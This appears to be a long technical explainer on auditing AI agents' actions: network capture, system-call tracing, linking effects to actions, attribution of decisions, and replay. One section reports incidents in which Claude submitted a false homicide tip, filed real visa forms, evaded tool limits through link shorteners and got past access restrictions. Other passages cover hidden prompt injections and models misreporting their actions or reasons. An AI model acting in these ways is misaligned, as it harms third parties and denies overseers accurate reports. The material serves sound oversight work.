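The API converts the structured block into text before passing it to Claude, but it doesn't add the list of tabs to a zoomed image or to a screenshot returned without text. So the driver's report can include a new tab before Claude has any information about it.

The toolset also has actions for reading a tab's network requests and console messages. Anthropic leaves both off by default because some browser software can't supply this data and because it exposes Claude to more content controlled by web pages. If a developer enables network reading, Claude gets one line per request, with the method, address, status, content type and timing. For the booking, that line might include "POST /appointments, 200", where POST is the usual method for submitting a form and 200 means success. It doesn't include the appointment time that the page sent.

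These settings limit only what Claude can request. A driver can record all the traffic, including the contents of the form, while both actions are off. This is usually better, because the record is complete and a hostile page can't use its network traffic to pass instructions to the model. Enabling the reading actions doesn't replace recording, because Claude might never use them.

### Network capture

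A HAR file, the log of the browser's network traffic, can reveal background requests, autosaved drafts and repeated submissions. Cloudflare captures requests separately for each tab, with headers, contents, status codes and timing where available, and can export them as a HAR file. An operator has to switch recording on when the session starts and can't add it when reconnecting later. (HAR files can also help to replay a session, and they often contain passwords or access tokens.)

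A recorder misses any traffic from before it attached to a tab, so, as Anthropic warns, an empty list for a tab that was already open doesn't mean the tab had no traffic. A recording organised by tab may also miss requests from a service worker, a script that a website can run in the background outside any page.

A recorder inside the browser captures the contents of network traffic in readable form, even if the traffic is encrypted on its way to the server. A recorder elsewhere on the network would usually get only the server's address, the timing and the amount of data. But some sites, such as certain messaging services, encrypt the contents within the page before sending them, which makes them unreadable even in the browser's own record.

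Network capture also can't show what the server does after it replies. The clinic's server might return a "200" immediately and queue the email to the doctor for that evening. The browser isn't involved in sending the email, so the HAR file won't include it however long the recording runs.

### Operating-system tracing

A desktop agent can change files or start programs without using a browser. The operating system handles these operations, so a recorder at that level can log them whatever application is involved. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a recorder for Linux, built with eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system.

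AgentSight collects two streams of data. One contains the messages between the agent and its model, which AgentSight reads in plain text from the encryption library on the agent's machine. The other contains system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start a program or connect to a server. To limit the volume, AgentSight keeps only events from the agent's process and the processes it starts.

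In one test, a coding agent followed a link to a page with hidden instructions, read a file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second AI model reviewed them and correctly identified an attack. Recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average over three tasks. The AgentSight paper includes no rate of missed attacks or false alarms, and all its tests used agents that work through commands and tool calls.

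Tracing system calls is harder when an agent acts by clicking. If it deletes a file by clicking in the file manager, the file manager makes the system call, and the desktop probably started the file manager before the agent began. A filter that keeps only the agent's own processes would discard the record of the deletion. On a machine reserved for the agent, the operator can solve this by recording system calls from every application.

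System calls contain little detail about web pages. They can show that the browser connected to the clinic's server and saved a PDF, but not which appointment it booked. They also don't show what happened on the server.

### The application's own records

The clinic's database is the best evidence of what the clinic saved, especially if an audit log records the old value, the new value, the time and the account responsible for each change. The log can show that someone changed the appointment after the agent booked it. Neither the database nor the log will show why the agent chose that appointment.

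Most operators have no access to a clinic's database. Their driver can instead open the list of appointments in a fresh session and store what it finds, but this is weaker evidence because the clinic's display could be wrong. The timing of the check also matters. If an overnight job cancels duplicate bookings, a check at 10:16 could find two appointments and a check the next morning only one.

The clinic's records don't show what happened in other systems. A log entry that reads "sent to vaccination register" means only that the clinic's software attempted to send data. The organisation that runs the register would have to confirm whether the register changed.

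### Tying an effect to an action

After finding an off-screen effect, a reader has to work out which action caused it. The simplest method is a time window, which links each effect to an action that happened shortly before. AgentSight uses a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's reply. It also checks which process started which, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in a system call. Matching the text works well for a command such as "delete report.txt", but a click at (640, 60) contains no such text to match.

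Time windows produce false links on busy pages. Suppose the clinic's page autosaves every 10 seconds, regardless of what the agent does. With a half-second window, about 5% of actions will be followed by an autosave within the window by chance, or 10 in a session of 200 steps. A five-second window would catch more slow effects but would also include an unrelated autosave after about half of the actions.

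Chrome's debugging interface can supply better evidence, because for many requests it identifies the initiator, such as the line of a script that sent the request. An identifier that appears in both records is even more reliable. For example, an appointment number in the server's reply can connect a request in the HAR file to a row in the clinic's database.

Suppose the patient ends up with two appointments, and the combined record looks like this:

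| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15:22.310 | Driver | Call 0901: click on "Confirm" |
| 10:15:22.322 | Network | Request 71: submit booking; initiator: the button's click handler |
| 10:15:27.310 | Driver | Call 0901: error, page did not load within 5 seconds |
| 10:15:32.322 | Network | Request 72: submit booking; initiator: a retry timer in the page |
| 10:15:32.410 | Driver | Call 0902: click on "Confirm" |
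| 10:15:33.050 | Network | Reply to request 71: appointment 5512 |
| 10:15:33.190 | Network | Reply to request 72: appointment 5513 |

The agent clicked twice and the form was submitted twice, but the page's script sent the second submission, request 72. The request's initiator shows that the script sent the form again after waiting ten seconds for a reply. The second click can't have caused the request, which left the browser 88 milliseconds earlier. That click sent nothing, perhaps because the page had disabled the button.

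A log with times in whole seconds would give request 72 and the second click the same time. The driver's and browser's clocks also have to agree to within 88 milliseconds, so the driver should measure the offset between them. A half-second window after each click would link request 72 to neither, since the request came ten seconds after the first click and before the second.

After an error that left the outcome unknown, the agent still made the mistake of pressing "Confirm" again without checking for an existing appointment. On a page that left the button enabled, this could have created a third appointment.

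The clinic could have prevented the duplicate by giving each booking form a unique key and ignoring any second submission with the same key. The HAR file would still contain two submissions, but both replies would have the same appointment number, so two requests don't prove that there were two bookings.

An operator can also have the driver add the call's identifier to each request in an extra header. This works best on websites the operator runs, because other sites will probably ignore the header and a few may reject the request. The header identifies the call that was current when the request was sent, which isn't always the call that caused the request.

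### Benchmarks that check traffic or stored data

Researchers who test agents also need to know whether an action had the intended effect. WebArena, a widely used set of tasks on simulated websites, includes tasks that change a site's data. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) explains that for these tasks, the original WebArena checked whether the site had changed as expected, for instance whether the right items were in a shopping cart. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) reports that WorkArena, which uses real business software, queries the database behind the site and also runs code in the page to check for certain actions.

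Researchers audited all 812 WebArena tasks to produce a revised version, *WebArena Verified*. Many of the original checks looked up elements in the page and could break when the layout changed. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* describes the replacement, which extracts events from a HAR file and compares their addresses, form contents, headers and status codes with the expected values. The new check can require, for example, that the agent reached the checkout from the cart. If researchers later correct a task, they can re-evaluate an old run from the saved file.

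A successful request is only indirect evidence of what the server stored, although the researchers describe this check as verifying the stored state. In the "Ghost Commit" tests described earlier, the application accepts the agent's entry but saves a different one, so the request would look correct. The check could also miss a double submission. A developer can set it to examine only the last event or to accept any matching event, and two identical bookings would pass under either setting.

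A network check can fail an agent that completed the task correctly in another way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested Baya, an agent that calls a site's programming interface directly. The evaluator requires a particular browser request that Baya doesn't make, so the researchers went back to WebArena's original checks for tasks that had been judged by their result.

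Checks of stored data can be wrong too. REAL, a benchmark built on copies of popular websites, offers both a fixed check of the data a site keeps in the browser and a verdict from an AI model. *WAREX* (2025) reports using the model's verdict because it was considered more accurate.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of cases in which Claude affected real websites and servers. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

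In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, which Claude filled in and submitted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, which began "I may have information regarding this case." Claude claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the site contained no description of the perpetrator. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

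The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic could connect the text to a model and a task, while the website's records showed what had happened to the tip. A screenshot of the submitted form would not have shown the spam label or whether an investigator had received the tip.

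Fortune reports that Claude filled out the form but doesn't say which tool it used. The operator could have recorded clicks, page structure and a network request if Claude used a browser, but only the request if it used a program that sends the form's data directly. An alert on form submissions to outside websites would cover both cases, but it would have to exclude the many background requests that pages send by themselves.

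Claude also submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. In its report, Anthropic doesn't name the organisations involved. A practice site can look the same as the real one on screen, so the web address in a network log is better evidence of which site received a form.

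The link-shortening cases show why a log of arguments isn't enough even when the argument is a web address. The log would contain the short link, and the destination would appear only in a network record that includes redirects.

Finding such effects afterwards can take a lot of work. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar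 severity.

In all four incidents, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A reader who relied on the task description would have ruled out any effect on a real system. A network log of the outside servers each run contacted would have exposed the error and made the first scan largely unnecessary.

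## Tracing a decision to what the agent saw

A reader who knows every click and its effects may still not know why the agent booked the wrong clinic. The page may have listed the wrong address, the driver may have cut off the part of the page with the right address, or the model may have received the right address and booked the wrong clinic anyway. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs a record of what the model received before it decided.

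### Served, delivered and understood

In their EnvOS tests, Kadu and colleagues distinguish three events. A website serves a page when it returns the page to the browser. The driver delivers an observation when it sends the model text or an image from that page. The model understands the observation if it works out what the content means for the task. A server log can show that the site served the page, and a copy of the driver's request can show delivery, but a reader has to infer understanding from what the agent does next.

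| Event | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The site serves a page with the clinic's address | Server log | Whether the driver sent the address to the model |
| The driver sends the page's text and a screenshot | Copy of the request | Whether the model used the address |
| The clinic moves and the database changes | Database log | Whether the model received the new address |
| The agent books a session at the old address | Saved booking | Why it chose that address |

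### When the clinic moves during the booking

The main EnvOS experiment tested what agents do when information they have already received goes out of date. The agent had to book a vaccination using a mailbox, a calendar and a booking portal. One page of the portal listed the location of each session. After the site had served that page, the agent's next request to the booking form triggered a location change in the database. The agent got no notice of the change but could reopen the page at any time.

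Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions, which differed only in what the agent saw just before confirming.

| Shown before confirmation | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the session, with a link to its record | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

In 13 of the 16 bookings, the agent succeeded when it saw the current location and failed when it saw only the reminder, and the reverse never happened. If showing the location made no difference, the probability of all 13 differences being in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. The result remains significant after correcting for the paper's 12 comparisons. The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with a reminder.

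If the agent didn't reopen the page and the model received no other information, the model never saw the new location. A reader who had only the database and the saved booking might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it. The fix is also different from the one for an agent that ignores information, because the clinic can solve this problem by showing the current location on its confirmation page.

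The experiment doesn't establish why showing the location helped. Showing it may have drawn the agent's attention to the contradiction, or saved the agent a few of its 48 permitted actions. The researchers also ran each booking only once per condition, in an artificial clinic.

In a second experiment, the agent approved insurance claims. The correct amount was the claim minus the deductible, or the policy's current limit if that was lower. The limit changed after the agent had opened the policy. In one case, the claim minus the deductible was 3,931.22 and the limit rose from 1,400 to 3,575, so the correct amount was 3,575. Claude Sonnet 5 approved 1,400, the old limit.

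Sonnet succeeded in 1 of 10 cases without extra information and in 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. This difference was significant before correction for 12 comparisons but not after. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0 to 5 of 10, which was not significant. Opus 5 succeeded in all 10 cases either way because it requested the policy again each time. The wording of the instructions may explain why Opus checked the policy but not the clinic's location. The instructions for this task referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contained no such hint.

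### What the researchers could not reconstruct

Even this unusually careful archive doesn't contain everything the models received. It lacks the page titles and the lists that define the agent's numbered element references. It also lacks the system prompt and tool definitions built into the command-line program that ran the Claude models. The published files omit the screenshots because of their size.

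The record of a run can include a screenshot that the model never saw. According to a detailed account of earlier runs with the same kind of interface, the driver put the page text directly into the model's input but supplied the screenshot as a file that the model had to open. The models did not open it on 243 of 2,548 steps, and 240 of those steps were by Sonnet 5.

Kadu and colleagues also tested whether their checking software could detect damaged records. They gave a Gemini agent the rules and copies of real records, and it designed 56 altered versions, of which 55 could be built. Of these, 39 were meant to be corrupt and 16 valid. The software caught 25 of the 39 corrupt records, while simple checks of the raw logs caught 4. It accepted another 12 corrupt records as clean and reached no verdict on the remaining 2. It also wrongly rejected 3 of the 16 valid records.

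The researchers dispute 19 of the agent's expected verdicts, partly because three of the supposedly altered records were identical to the originals. Without the disputed cases, the software caught 25 of 29 corrupt records and the simple checks caught 3. Part of the gap is because the simple checks didn't cover some fields, such as the reason a run had stopped.

The researchers altered a set of insurance records, removing the policy information from what the model had received before approval. The simple check missed this because it did not read the model's input. They also cut steps out of one run, and every checker accepted the shortened record because each looked only at the remaining steps. A later version that checked for missing steps caught all three new cases of this kind. Drivers can make such gaps easier to find by numbering the steps and storing the total.

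### Keeping the input exactly as sent

The screen, the page and the full conversation can all differ from the model's input. Drivers resize and crop images, shorten long pages, and remove old screenshots to make room for new ones. They may also replace earlier turns with a summary. The table shows how much the model's input could differ from the originals by turn 20 of a clinic booking.

| Content | In the operator's files | Sent to the model at turn 20 |
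|---|---|---|
| Patient's request | "Book me a flu vaccination, but not at Riverside" | "Patient wants a flu vaccination" |
| Screenshots 1 to 17 | All, at 1512 by 982 | None |
| Screenshots 18 to 20 | All, at 1512 by 982 | All, at 1330 by 864 |
| Page text | 7,420 characters | The first 3,000 characters |

The summary dropped the patient's instruction. If the agent then books a session at Riverside, a reader of the full conversation will wrongly think it disobeyed the patient. Such losses are common. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints.

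The driver can avoid such confusion by saving each request to the model immediately before sending it. It can store identical images only once to save space. It should keep the resized or cropped image as well as the full-size screenshot, because a different version of the image software may produce slightly different pixels from the same screenshot.

The archive should keep an old screenshot even after it is removed from the model's input, because the driver can't retake it. The archive should also note the turn at which the model stopped receiving the screenshot.

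Even an exact copy of the request may be an incomplete record of what the agent saw if the provider's server keeps its own state. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of open models in which the server retained data from steps that the driver had undone. In 25 of 63 cases, this data changed a protected decision, even though the request did not contain the text. They expect the problem mainly in sessions that keep such data between turns. Operators who run the model themselves can log the server's session and cache identifiers, while others can record that this information is unavailable.

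It also helps to give each passage an identifier and keep that identifier when the driver summarises the passage or copies it into the agent's memory. Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 120 runs with planted faults. Their full records identified the step where the fault began in 98.3% of runs, compared with 16.7% for logs of tool calls. Without the links between passages, the rate fell to 48.3%. The researchers chose both the faults and the fields to record, so results on real failures would probably be worse.

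### Text outside the picture, and instructions inside it

A page can contain text that no screenshot shows, such as text further down the page, in an element's accessible name, or in white letters on a white background. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) mentions a newspaper investigation that found researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, in white or tiny text, asking AI reviewers for positive reviews. A website can hide instructions for a booking agent in the same way. If the driver sends the page text to the model, the model will receive instructions that are invisible in the session video.

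Images cause the reverse problem. A banner may contain the words "Only Riverside has vaccine left" as part of a picture, with no matching text in the DOM, so a search of the text log wouldn't find them. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which agents that could see the screen clicked on adversarial pop-ups in most trials, even though people would recognise and ignore them. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help.

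The archive therefore needs both the text and the images, with a note of which ones the model received. The note can also rule out a suspected cause. If an instruction appeared only in a screenshot that the model never received, it can't have influenced the decision.

### Finding the passage that mattered

The simplest way to trace an action is to search the model's earlier input for the same content. If the agent typed appointment number 5512, a reader can search for that number and find the email it came from. This works well for names, addresses and long numbers, but not for clicks by coordinate, and common values can produce false matches. In earlier EnvOS runs, a rule meant to detect whether an agent had reported the change of location matched an unrelated appointment at the same clinic.

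Removing a passage and asking the model again gives better evidence. The driver sends the archived input from just before the decision and collects the model's next action without performing it, so the test can't make a second booking and still works if the website has changed. Models can respond differently to the same input, so the driver has to repeat the test.

Suppose the model chooses Riverside in 18 of 20 runs with the banner and in 2 of 20 without it. The banner raises the rate from 10% to 90%, a difference of 80 percentage points. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 52 to 90 points, which still leaves little doubt that the banner matters. If we assume that the banner never discourages the model from choosing Riverside, we can also estimate how often it was necessary:

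$$\frac{0.90 - 0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.89$$

In about 89% of the cases where the model chose Riverside with the banner present, it would have chosen differently without the banner. The banner therefore probably caused the original booking, but that booking could have been among the other 11%. These figures apply only to the same model with the rest of its input unchanged.

Removing one passage at a time can miss passages that influenced a decision, as Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain in *TracLLM*. If an email also recommends Riverside, removing either the email or the banner may leave the rate at 18 of 20, so that neither seems to matter. Removing both might reduce it to 2 of 20. The same can happen when a sentence appears in both the page text and the screenshot and the test removes only one copy. Testing each passage alone, with the others removed, can miss passages that affect a decision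 only in combination, such as "northern clinics are closed on Tuesday" and "Hillside is a northern clinic".

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles both problems by averaging a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. In the email example, the banner adds 80 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is (80 + 0) / 2 = 40 points, and the email's value is also 40. But 20 passages have more than a million combinations. TracLLM reduces the work by scoring groups of passages, discarding the groups that contribute least, and splitting the rest until single passages remain. It uses the model's probability of producing the recorded output, which some providers don't make available.

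### Looking inside a model

Some methods use the model's internal calculations. AttnTrace uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each part of its input when it produces a word. It counts only the words with the highest weights in each passage, because most words in an influential passage receive little attention and would pull down an average. It also repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages, because several influential passages can divide the attention between them.

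An operator can't read these weights in a closed model. Wang, Geng and colleagues suggest using an open model instead, but this shows which passages influence the open model, and they may not be the ones that influenced the model that made the booking.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, developed a method for agents' longer histories. It reveals the history one step at a time and measures how much each step $C_i$ increases the probability $p$ of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took:

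$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

If opening the sessions page raises the probability of choosing Riverside from 2% to 60%, that step's score is log 30, or about 3.4. The method then tests individual sentences within the highest-scoring steps. The researchers tested the method on eight cases they had constructed. In one case, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair, and the highest-scoring step was a message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. A weakness of the method is that it gives little credit to a passage that repeats something the agent has already read.

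A single action can also have several sources. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a reservation. A company policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's first message explains which reservation it chose. The paper's method therefore starts from a specific question about the action. It uses small open models to compare the actual action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, and measures how sensitive the models' preference between the two is to each part of the history.

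| Method | Test | Result | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | Finding false texts planted by an attack | Found 89% | Not given for this test |
| AttnTrace | Finding planted instructions | 95% of the texts it selected were malicious, and it found 95% of all malicious texts; 80% and 80% for TracLLM | About 10 seconds; over 100 for TracLLM |
| Query-conditioned attribution | Finding the source of an agent's action, 1,041 questions | 64.5% correct; 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general model tested | 7.4 seconds; 14.1 for Sonnet |

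Tracing an ordinary action is harder than finding text that an attacker planted to control the output, so the lower score in the last row doesn't mean the method is worse. But an auditor who relied on it would get the wrong source more than a third of the time. On a separate benchmark of failed runs, the method identified the exact step responsible in 23.8% of computer-generated cases and 15.5% of hand-made ones. Newer models such as Opus 5 weren't in the comparison and may do better.

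*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides another benchmark for long runs, which labels the main source of an action and the chain of steps that followed. The tests in the table all used text, so accuracy may differ for something the model read in a screenshot. An investigator can still blank out part of an image and ask the model again. For now, attribution is most useful for choosing which passages to test this way.

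### The model's own explanation

A model often explains its action, for instance by writing "I'm choosing Riverside because it has the earliest appointment." These explanations take little space to store and help a reader understand what the agent was apparently trying to do, but they are weaker evidence of why it acted. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, ordinary program code writes the audit records because a model "may misreport what it read or why it acted". Wang, Zou and colleagues found that planted instructions can also make a model cite the wrong passages when it is asked afterwards which ones it used.

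Models can misreport what they did. In the one insurance case that Sonnet 5 failed when the current policy was displayed, it approved the correct amount, but its final report didn't match the saved record.

A reader can check part of an agent's explanation against the archive. If the agent wrote "I checked the policy again", the server log should contain a second request for the policy, and the model's input should contain the reply. The statement is false if either is missing. Even if both are present, the agent may have based its decision on something else.

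Repeated runs can also test the agent's stated reasons. Suppose only 5 of the 18 explanations for choosing Riverside mention the banner. By the earlier estimate, the banner was necessary for about 16 of the 18 choices, so at least 11 explanations left out something that changed the decision. An auditor who had only the explanations would attribute those choices to the appointment times.

A model's own notes can also influence its later decisions. In the EnvOS runs, the model received only the current page, a list of its past actions and its own short notes. In the earlier runs, the driver cut off 126 of these notes at 300 characters. A wrong address in a note from step 5 can cause a wrong booking at step 20, even if the note didn't reflect the model's real reasoning. The driver should therefore archive the notes as part of the model's input, in the shortened form that the model received.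 An investigator can then correct the address in the note and see whether the model still makes the same booking.

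## Replaying a session after the page has changed

An investigator can rerun the model on its archived input, but this tests only one decision. Finding out what the agent would have done next requires a page that responds to clicks, and the clinic's page may have changed since the booking.

People use the word "replay" for three different activities:

| Activity | Question it answers | What it needs |
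|---|---|---|
| Watching a recording | What happened during the session? | Video, screenshots or a DOM recording |
| Reloading the page as it was | What else did the page contain, and how did its controls work? | Saved page files or network responses |
| Running the actions or the agent again | Would it happen again, or would a fix prevent it? | A working copy of the site, or the live site |

Products sold as "session replay" usually only let users watch a recording. Cloudflare, for example, lets users watch its DOM recordings for 30 days, then deletes them. The *A11y-CUA Dataset* offers "replayable traces", but these don't include the servers behind the websites.

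### Why old actions fail

Suppose someone repeats the clicks and keystrokes from the clinic booking six months later.

| Recorded action | What has changed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Click at (640, 60) | A new banner has pushed the form down | The click lands on the banner |
| Click ref_4 | The driver has numbered the new page's elements afresh | An error, or a click on another element |
| Open "My appointments" | The login has expired | A login page, which receives the next keystrokes |
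| Choose Tuesday at 9:00 | Another patient has taken it | The appointment is missing from the list |

A shop's stock and prices change in the same way, so a repeated order can fail or cost more.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interface versions imitating different eras of web design. The tasks and data stayed the same, but some versions put the search box at the bottom of the page or replaced its button with an icon. A sequence of actions recorded on one version couldn't be reused on another, but a written plan could. People refined each plan on a single version, and an agent following the plans then completed 757 of 768 training tasks across the versions. This result is a good reason to keep the model's explanations with the record of its actions. However, an agent following an old plan chooses new actions, so the result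 is a new session.

Even the tasks go out of date. *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of website copies for testing agents, reports that changes to live sites had made 22% of the tasks in one benchmark obsolete, and that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in another. *WebForge* (2026) cites a count in which 12% of sampled tasks from a third benchmark expired within a year. These tasks are goals written in ordinary language, and a recording's exact coordinates would probably expire much sooner.

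### How a stored recording decays

Unlike a video, a DOM recording can degrade over time even if its file stays intact, because it links to images, fonts and sometimes stylesheets that it doesn't contain.

An address can stop working (link rot) or return different content (content drift). *Pew Research On Link Rot* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) quotes a finding that 25% of the pages Pew had collected from 2013 through 2023 were inaccessible by October 2023. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) reports that the content had changed for over 75% of the web references checked in scholarly papers. Both studies covered linked pages, so the rates for images and fonts may differ.

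It can be hard to notice when a replay mixes recorded content with newer content from the website. For example, if a clinic moves and replaces the map on its website, a replay of an older booking may show the new map next to the old address. A viewer could then wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the map.

The number of missing files does not show how badly a replay has decayed. Brunelle, Kelly and colleagues (2014) point out in *Not All Mementos Are Created Equal* that some files matter much more to a page than others. For example, a missing stylesheet can rearrange the whole form, while a missing logo may be harmless.

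### Self-contained snapshots

The simplest remedy is to store everything the page displays in one file:

1. The driver waits for the page to load, then copies the DOM, the contents of the form fields and the scroll position.
2. It adds the images, fonts and stylesheets that the browser has already loaded.
3. It removes the scripts and replaces web addresses with links to the stored copies.

The file then opens without a network connection. Since no scripts run, the current time and random numbers can't change what it shows, but a button such as "Next week" does nothing. Images that load only on scrolling may be missing, and the driver has to save canvases as images.

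Public web archives face the same choice between a stable copy and a working one. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) compares copies of OpenStreetMap, an online map, from two such archives. The Wayback Machine keeps the site's scripts, so a visitor can still move the map. Archive.Today removes the scripts and preserves only the page's final appearance.

### Playing back network responses

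The page's buttons work only if its scripts can run and get responses to their requests. A WARC (Web ARChive) file stores a browser's requests and the servers' responses, much as a HAR file does. During playback, a program intercepts each request from the page and its scripts, looks for the same request in the file, and returns the recorded response.

A HAR file can be used to replay a session after the page has changed only if it includes the contents of the responses. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) saved 108 HAR files with headers only, to reduce storage and avoid capturing users' content. Such files can show which requests a page made, but they can't be used to rebuild the page.

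*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses WARC files of 29 real websites to test agents on short tasks such as picking a date. Each run has its own copy of the page, and the agent can't change the real site. However, the copy supports only the interactions that the file covers. It is often impossible to record sites that block robots, and URLs containing times, random numbers or session codes need special handling.

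On the clinic's site, playback could go wrong in several ways:

| Cause | In the booking | Result on playback |
|---|---|---|
| Current time | The page asks for appointments from tomorrow onwards | It requests a date that isn't in the file |
| Random numbers | A script adds a new code to each address | The request matches nothing in the file |
| Request never recorded | The agent opens a clinic it skipped the first time | An error or an empty page |
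| Live connection | The server normally announces when someone takes an appointment | No announcements arrive |
| Server state | The agent chooses 11:00 instead of 9:00 | An error, or the old confirmation for 9:00 |

The playback program can set the page's clock to the time of the session and supply a fixed sequence of random numbers. When matching requests to recorded responses, it can also ignore the parts of an address that change every time, but if it ignores too much, it may return Tuesday's appointments when the page requests Wednesday's. It can't generate responses that weren't recorded, because the file contains the server's old responses and not the software that produced them.

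*Web Execution Bundles* measured how closely playback matches the original visit by counting how often scripts on 8,150 websites called certain browser functions, first live and then from the saved files. Only 54% of the counts matched, for both HAR and WARC files. Both runs used the same browser, so changes in browser software can't explain the gap. Some mismatches came from content that depends on a live server, such as bot checks and advertisements. A mismatch doesn't necessarily change the page's appearance, so the figure is weak evidence of how many pages looked wrong.

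When a modified browser recorded the function calls during the original visit, 93% of the counts matched. This is a better record of what the page did, but an investigator can't use it to find out what another click would have done.

Browser changes add further differences when a session is played back years later. Around 2015, for example, Chromium stopped loading insecure scripts on secure pages, so some functions of an older page may no longer work. The operator should therefore keep a copy of the browser with the recording.

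### Restoring a virtual machine

For a desktop agent, the operator can save the state of the virtual machine, including its disk and memory. Restoring that state brings back every open program as it was, including any half-filled form and the cursor's position in it. A snapshot of the disk alone would lose the form's unsaved entries.

Restoring the machine from a snapshot doesn't restore the clinic's server, where the login may have expired and the appointment may be gone. Open connections will have dropped, and timers in the page may all fire at once when the machine's clock catches up with the present. Combining the snapshot with recorded network responses avoids some of these problems, but then the limits of playback apply.

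Pausing a machine can also interfere with the recording. Kernel tried to pause and resume its cloud browsers around recordings, but the video recorder couldn't handle this, so the company keeps each machine running until its recording ends.

Full snapshots are too large to take at every step. For a machine with 4 GB of memory, 200 snapshots would need up to 800 GB before compression. It is more realistic to take one at the start and one before each consequential action.

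### Pages assembled from different dates

If the operator's copy lacks a file, a public archive may have it. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that about one in four web addresses in its sample no longer worked, but only one in ten was both broken and missing from the Wayback Machine. Public archives are much less useful for pages behind a login, such as a patient's list of appointments.

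An archived page may also never have existed in the form shown. The archive labels it with the capture time of the main document, but the images and styles may have been captured on other dates. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) gives the example of a weather page from December 2004 with an image captured 1.8 months earlier.

An image captured earlier than the main page may still be correct, because the site may have used the same one throughout. The framework therefore uses five labels (yes, possibly, probably not, no and unknown) for whether each file existed in its archived state when the archive captured the main page. For example, if the archive captured the page in February and an image in March, and the server reported that the image had last changed in January, the same image was probably in use in February.

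Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*, found that at most 38.7% of the archived pages they examined were consistent in time, and at most 17.9% were also complete. Taking files from several archives raised average completeness by 3.1% to 4.1% but made the pages less consistent. An investigator who fills gaps this way may get a more convincing but less accurate page.

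A driver that saves every file during the session largely avoids the problem. It should start with an empty browser cache, or the network recording may omit files that the browser already had. If someone later adds a file from elsewhere, the record should include its source and date.

### Altering how an archived page appears

Someone can also deliberately change how an archived page looks without touching the archive's stored files. *Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) demonstrated this on a 2011 copy of the Reuters home page in the Wayback Machine. The copy referred to a domain that nobody owned any more. The researchers bought the domain and used it to replace a headline and picture for everyone who viewed the copy, then undid the change.

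Lerner reports that 73% of 2,692 leading sites and 80% of 7,000 others had archived copies vulnerable to at least one such attack. In most cases, only the owner of a particular domain could carry out the attack. Of 840 archive addresses cited in legal documents, 57 were vulnerable to the type of attack used on the Reuters page. The researchers had no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

The Wayback Machine has since added browser rules to stop archived pages from loading live content, but Kirchner and colleagues still found ways around its defences. In seven of the eight archives they tested, a site's owner could prepare a page so that its archived copy could be changed later. The exception was Archive.Today, which removes scripts.

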